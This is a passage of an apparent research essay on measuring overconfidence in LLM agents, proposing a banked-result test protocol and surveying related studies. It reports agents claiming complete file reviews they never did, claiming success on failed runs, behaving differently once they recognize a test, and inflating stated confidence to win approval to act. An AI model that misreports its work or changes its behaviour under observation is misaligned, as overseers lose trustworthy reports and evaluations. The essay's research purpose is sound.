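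The auction results also show that taking on a lot of work is not in itself a mistake. Gemini 3 Pro's stated chance of success averaged 93%, and it solved 81% of the tasks and won 85% of its simulated auctions. GPT-5.2 also solved 81%, but its stated chance averaged 63% and it won only 5% of its auctions. Gemini earned 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 earned less than 1 cent. The overconfident model did better because most of the tasks were worth taking. Researchers should therefore check whether the extra tasks an agent accepts lose money, as Malmendier and Tate did by checking how investors reacted to each deal.

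Like the press measure, outside judgments of transcripts can depend too much on how confident the subject sounds. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had five language models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Transcripts with confident closing language got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, regardless of the actual outcome. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65.

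Researchers also can't check the readers on one agent and assume they will be equally accurate on another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so researchers would have to check a random sample of the readings for every agent in the comparison.

A safer test compares what an agent claims with what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents using 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80% of those runs, its final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

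These responses were misleading but not necessarily overconfident, because an agent may know that it skipped a file. Before applying a penalty for missed files, a researcher could offer the agent a quick chance to open any it had skipped. An agent that believed it had read everything would have no reason to accept.

### A secured result as the agent's stock option

Suppose a coding agent has a working fix worth 60 points. It can stop and keep the 60 points, or it can try to rewrite the whole module. The agent gets 100 points if the rewrite succeeds, but a failed rewrite breaks the fix and leaves it with 0. When researchers make the agent continue from this point many times, the rewrite succeeds 45% of the time. Continuing is worth 45 points on average, 15 fewer than stopping.

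If 0 points have a utility of 0, the agent should continue only if it believes its chance of success is at least *u*(60)/*u*(100). The table shows this threshold for three utility functions.

| Attitude to risk | Utility of *x* points | Lowest belief that justifies continuing | Compared with the true 45% | Most often a calibrated agent could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | *x* | 60% | At least 15 points too high | 75% of cases |
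| Risk-averse | √*x* | 77% | At least 32 points too high | 58% of cases |
| Risk-seeking | *x*² | 36% | Not necessarily too high | Every case |

The last column is the true 45% divided by the threshold, the same limit as in the answer-or-abstain example. A risk-neutral agent that continues in 90% of cases must therefore be overconfident in some of them. The risk-seeking agent could continue every time with accurate beliefs, though it would lose 15 points on average.

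The threshold also depends on how many points the agent believes it already has. If a risk-averse agent with square-root utility has 100 points from earlier tasks, continuing means giving up a certain total of 160 for a chance at 200, and it keeps 100 if it fails. Its threshold drops from 77% to 64%. The reserve matters even more under the utility function that Malmendier and Tate assumed for CEOs. With no reserve, the agent should continue only if success is certain, while with 100 points in reserve the threshold is 81%. An executive's reserve is real wealth, but an agent's depends on how it interprets the prompt, so each trial should start from the same total.

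Known-odds bets with the same payoffs can show which threshold applies to a particular agent.

The nearest published tasks are push-your-luck games. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), an agent pumps up 30 balloons one at a time. Each pump adds a point, and the agent can stop at any time and keep the points, but it loses that balloon's points if the balloon bursts. In a related card game, the agent turns over cards until it stops or finds a losing one. These games have the right structure, but success depends on luck instead of the agent's skill. They could help measure attitudes to risk, particularly the card game, where the agent knows how many losing cards there are.

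*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also separates beliefs from decisions, in drone navigation, medical triage and investing. The agents rate how risky the situation is, and the researchers record how cautiously the agents act. To study overconfidence, the researchers would have to ask each agent about its own chance of success instead.

### A test protocol

Researchers have to measure the agent's success rate from its results rather than from anything it states. They can save its work at the moment of choice, remove the option to bank, and run the agent from there many times. If 45 of 100 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 55%, which excludes the risk-neutral threshold of 60%. If 9 of 20 runs succeed, the interval is about 26% to 66%, which includes the threshold, so 20 runs are too few to tell whether the agent's success rate is below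 it.

Researchers should test rewrites at points where the agent chose to bank as well as where it continued. If rewrites succeed 70% of the time where it continues and 20% where it banks, the agent is choosing well, even if rewrites succeed only 45% of the time across all points. This corresponds to asking whether CEOs who held their options had inside information. Researchers can also assign tasks to agents at random, whereas Malmendier and Tate had to assume that overconfident CEOs were not drawn to particular kinds of company.

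Next, they should vary the amount the agent can bank, for example from 20 to 100 points in steps of 20. A risk-neutral agent that accurately believes it has a 45% chance of success would continue at 20 and 40 and bank at 60 or more. If it continues at 60 but banks at 80, its revealed belief is between 60% and 80%. Offering 100 points tests whether the agent continues out of habit, because at that level it has nothing left to gain.

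Several amounts are better than one because the share of risky choices is a poor measure of an agent's overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that a modest drop in overconfidence greatly reduced the number of risky decisions their models made. If many of an agent's beliefs lie just above its threshold, lowering them slightly can change most of its choices.

The choices should also cover different kinds of work, such as coding, research and planning, because risk-taking in one task may not carry over to another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, using balloon and card games. It identified internal directions that separated a model's riskier choices from its safer ones. Pushing a model along a direction found in one game strongly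 changed how it played that game, but the effect on the other game was only 7% as large. If an agent looks overconfident in coding but not in research, researchers should not call it overconfident in general.

Stated probabilities should come from a separate copy of the conversation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured confidence before offering the models the option to abstain, so that the option could not influence it. For the banked-result test, the experimenter could use one copy to ask for the chance that the rewrite will work and another to offer the choice.

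Asking a model about its general attitude to risk can't replace observing its choices, because a model can describe itself as more cautious without playing more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues also built internal directions from descriptions of risk-taking or personality. These changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons with random directions, but changed their play in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices showed roughly the reverse pattern, changing play more than questionnaire answers.

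A third copy should continue the work without a question or a bet, because measuring confidence can change how the agent works. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents list the main claims behind a draft answer, score each one and recheck the least certain. On Humanity's Last Exam, this method raised the accuracy of four models and reduced their overconfidence by 11 to 21 points. The rechecking may have helped more than the bets, but either would make a tested agent behave differently from an untested one.

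The last step is to test whether the indicator predicts failures on new tasks better than ability does. Kaplan and colleagues showed why this matters when they found that Longholders also had lower general ability. For agents, a researcher could fit

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × ability + β₃ × indicator

on one set of tasks and predict failures on another. Ability would be the agent's success rate on a third set. If the indicator doesn't improve the predictions, it may only be a roundabout measure of ability.

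The new tasks have to let the agent avoid failure, for instance by settling for a smaller result or handing the work back. Overconfidence may not change the quality of the code an agent writes, but it should change whether the agent submits bad code. On tasks that require a submission, an overconfident agent and a well-calibrated one could fail equally often.

Sample size could still be a problem. Kaplan and colleagues had only nine Longholders, too few to include further explanatory variables. An agent experiment can easily produce thousands of runs, but they may come from a dozen models, several of them closely related. The experiment would then provide good evidence about which tasks make a given model overconfident, but much weaker evidence about which models are overconfident in general.

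### Agents that recognize the test

An offer to bank 60 points looks like a test, and agents are good at recognizing tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Removing the transcripts in which an agent mentions a test would therefore leave in most of those in which it recognized one.

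It is less clear how much agents change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the behavior changed.

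One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If Fable 5.2 treats risky choices the same way, it could look well calibrated in a test and still take excessive risks with users' work.

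The wording of a test can also affect confidence directly. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that GPT-OSS-20B made fewer confident mistakes when the prompt included praise for caution, and gave shorter, riskier answers when it included praise for competence. Mentioning overconfidence in a prompt could easily have a similar effect.

Researchers can reduce the problem by building the choice into ordinary work. For example, an agent with a working fix and a deadline could decide whether to deliver the fix or attempt the rewrite first. Researchers could then repeat the task and tell the agent it is being tested. A large change in its choices would be a warning that recognizing a test affects them, but a small change might only mean that the agent had already guessed. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models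 recognize a given evaluation. Researchers could use it to compare versions of the task and keep the least recognizable.

### Training on the score

If customers or regulators use an overconfidence score, developers have a reason to train agents to do well on it. An agent could learn to bank whenever it sees this kind of offer without becoming any better at judging its code. Buchanan and Foster trained a model toward chosen levels of risk aversion, so training an agent to do this would probably not be difficult.

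Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove a related result for stated confidence. Suppose an agent may act without approval if it states at least an 80% chance of success. Training penalizes inaccurate confidence by *w*(*r* − *p*)², where *r* is the stated probability, *p* is the true one and *w* is the weight on accuracy. It also gives the agent a reward *A* whenever it gets to act. An agent with a 60% chance of success loses only 0.04*w* by stating 80%, so exaggerating increases its total reward if *A* is larger than 0.04*w*.

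The incentive depends on how confidence affects approval. If the chance of approval equals the stated probability, the best report is *p* + *A*/(2*w*), which is too high unless *p* is already 100%. Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions in 540 experimental settings by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The results supported all five hypotheses and were replicated in two more families of open models.

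Choices could shift in the opposite direction. If agents that bank more often in tests get more freedom afterward, training will favor agents that look cautious in tests. Researchers could detect this by offering gambles that even a cautious agent should take, such as continuing for a 90% chance at 100 points instead of banking 10. An agent that has just learned to bank will turn these down.

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, which they call commitment and role separation. To separate roles in a behavioral test, an outside group could hold the tasks and keep the results out of training. The group could also compare agents' results on published tasks and new private ones. If an agent looks well calibrated only on the published tasks, its developer has probably trained it on them, deliberately or not.

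### Unreal rewards

Points and invented money have no value outside the prompt, so agents may not treat them as real stakes. The evidence is mixed. In Todasco's study, the models' accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points over four rounds when they bet an invented currency, compared with 2.9 percentage points when they only made predictions. The imaginary stakes may have made the models pay more attention to their mistakes. But accuracy in the betting runs also started 4 percentage points lower, which left more room to improve, and each condition had only nine runs.

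*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) is less encouraging. In a gambling game with visible odds, people bet much more as their chances improved, while models adjusted their bets less. A Claude model consistently bet over 60% of its points. An observer who saw only the bets it made when its chances were lower might call it overconfident, even though it bet heavily whatever the odds.

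One remedy is to check that an agent responds to stakes in simple gambles before inferring anything from its choices. Another is to use a budget that the agent needs for the rest of its work. In *R³-Bench* (2026), agents divide a fixed number of actions among several programming problems. In one case, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six problems. It used all ten on a single problem, failed to solve it and never started the other five. Eight actions would have been enough to solve four of them.

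Such a budget lets the researcher estimate what the agent gives up by persisting, which is what its remaining actions would have earned elsewhere. The budget doesn't show why the agent persisted. DeepSeek-Chat may have overrated its chances, or it may have worked on one problem at a time without comparing them. Its chosen problem was also in an easy category, so it had some reason to expect success at the start. Researchers could pause the agent after each failed attempt and ask a separate copy to estimate the chance that its next action would solve the problem.

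### Scaffolds that force or forbid choices

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and controls when a run ends. If the scaffold makes a choice for the agent, that choice isn't evidence of what the agent believes. Advani found an extreme case among agents that operated simulated phone apps and recorded whether they had succeeded. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished, so Advani excluded them. An indicator that treated every recorded success as a sign of confidence would have ranked them as the most overconfident.

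The agents in the other two designs could record failure, but they claimed success in 76% of the failed runs that had a recorded outcome. This is better evidence of a problem with the agents, though it could still reflect a trained habit of reporting success. The models were old, and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Scaffolds can also change how much checking agents do. Smyth and colleagues ran the same models with instructions that either required or prohibited delegating parts of a review to other agents. Requiring delegation led the agents to cover more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. A researcher who treated skipped files as a sign of overconfidence would have reached different conclusions about the same model depending on this instruction.

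Before running the test, researchers should tell the agent to take each option once, to confirm that both work. The prompt should describe banking and continuing equally clearly, and each should come first in some runs. Researchers should run each model in at least two scaffolds and report the result for each combination. If the point at which an agent switches from continuing to banking changes more between scaffolds than between models, the test is measuring the scaffold more than the model's beliefs.
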